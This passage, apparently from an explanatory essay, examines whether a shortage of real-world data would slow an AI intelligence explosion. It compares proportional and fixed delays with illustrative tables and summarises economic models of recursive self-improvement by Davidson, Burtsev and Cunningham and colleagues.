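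Herbie Bradley, whose division into quantity, quality and coverage Davidson uses, takes the opposite position from Rein. Reed quotes him objecting to modelling an AI company as "a black box separate from the world". Reed also credits him with the point that the tasks may change. If AI took over the routine part of an accountant's job, the remaining work would be different, and records of the old job would be a poor guide to it.

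Rein's conjecture and Bradley's objection could both be right, because a company may not be able to find an ideal algorithm even if one exists. Even if some learning rule could get everything it needed from today's archives, researchers would still have to recognize it among thousands of rules that do equally well on stored tests and perform differently only in the outside world. They might need new data to tell these rules apart.

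### Delays that shrink and delays that do not

Davidson's main claim is that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In Forethought's newsletter version, he gives the example of a system that, without a data bottleneck, would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, the steps might take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be faster. He reasons that neither step can draw on a stock of superhuman data, so the bottleneck slows both equally.

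But an equal handicap could slow each step by the same percentage or by the same number of months. If each step required two extra months of observation, the steps would take 6 months and 3 months. Over two steps this looks much like Davidson's version, but over many steps the difference is large.

The table uses invented figures, not Davidson's or Reed's. Without a shortage of data, each step takes half as long as the one before.

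| | No data delay | Each step takes half as long again | Each step needs 3 extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| Step 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Step 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Total after 4 steps | 22.5 | 33.75 | 34.5 |
| Total after 8 steps | 23.9 | 35.9 | 47.9 |

With a proportional delay, each step takes half as long as the last, and the total never exceeds 36 months. With a fixed delay, the steps also get shorter, but none is shorter than three months, so progress approaches four steps a year. After four steps the two totals are almost the same, so an observer could not tell from the total alone which kind of delay applied. By the eighth step, the fixed delay has doubled the total time, which is the most that Davidson expects.

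Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Suppose an AI system gains a small advantage in research ability. After a delay τ, which covers the whole cycle of developing its successor, the advantage returns multiplied by a number ℛ. If ℛ is greater than 1, small advantages grow from cycle to cycle. However much research the system does per month, their growth rate cannot exceed

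ln ℛ / τ

If ℛ is 2 and the cycle takes three months, an advantage can double at most once every three months. Extra researchers or chips bring the system closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle raises it. Burtsev's delay would include any wait for observations that a successor needed, but it is not specific to data. His result describes how a small advantage grows at one stage of development, so it is not a forecast of total capability.

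Whether data delays would shrink therefore matters more than how long they are at first. Davidson's two problems inside the explosion can both be solved mostly with computation. A system can deal with the paradigm tax by generating examples, and it can get past the human-quality ceiling by thinking longer. If better software speeds up this work too, a proportional delay is a reasonable approximation. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument about training runs, which may take months now but could get shorter as algorithms improve.

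For data from the economy, Davidson relies on a better learning rule and on many people recording at once. These can make a large collection much faster, but they don't shorten the wait for a result that takes two years. Reed expects the useful data to come from difficult interaction with the world, one attempt after another, with each attempt revealing what the next one has to fix. He doesn't divide progress into steps or estimate a minimum wait, but if his description is right, the delay would be closer to fixed.

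In one intermediate case, the wait starts at three months and becomes a fifth shorter at each step, because researchers find quicker measurements that predict the slow results. The four steps would then take 15, 8.4, 4.9 and 3.0 months. The waits would total at most 15 months, however many steps there were. The explosion would keep accelerating, but eventually only as fast as the researchers could shorten the wait.

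A system could also work on the next step's calculations while it waited. If the three-month observations overlapped completely with the research, the steps would take 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. The delay would add no time to the first three steps, but no later step could take less than three months. So Davidson could be right about the early part of an explosion even if some of the delays could not be shortened.

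### Data in an economic model

Davidson's and Reed's forecasts are informal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a model in which AI capability depends on algorithms, computing power and data. Its central condition, in simplified notation, is

r × a × b > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, *a* is the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in AI capability, and *b* is the percentage increase in capability from a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency. The simple model at the start of this section assumed that *a* × *b* is 1, because software that is twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the product instead.

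Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, scaled so that *b* is about 6.5. The condition then requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%. The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high.

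This result depends heavily on the estimate of past progress. Anson Ho's best guess is that AI software improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With everything else unchanged, *r* would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the recent 9%. But Ho's figure includes the benefit of better data, so it is a fair guide to a software intelligence explosion only if AI can keep improving its data without the human expertise that companies now buy.

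Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how much the need for data would slow self-improvement. They cite research on both sides, including an argument that a data bottleneck is unlikely because most algorithmic progress lets models do more with the same data. They think better filtering of web text is probably a one-time gain. Data for later training might be easier to expand, and AI could help produce it. They found almost no public figures on what AI companies spend on data.

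Their model also allows for a data loop through the economy. More capable AI earns more money and does more work, which produces more data, which makes AI more capable. Deployment would then be a source of improvement, as Reed and Patel expect. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation, partly because they expect loops through the economy to be slower than the loop through research.

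They also distinguish "narrow" capability, the ability to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, the ability to do other valuable work. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while a shortage of data held back broad capability. An AI might become superhuman at designing neural networks but remain mediocre at running a factory. Davidson would then be right about the explosion, and Reed would be right about most of the economy, at least until somebody discovered a learning rule efficient enough for broad capability to catch up.

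A note by two of the paper's authors, published by METR (2026), lists data among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Surveys offer little evidence on how much the need for data would slow self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a pilot study from August 2025 in which participants gave the probability that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert estimated 20%, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated 8%. These estimates cover acceleration as a whole, so some participants may have given a low probability because they expected a shortage of chips rather than data.
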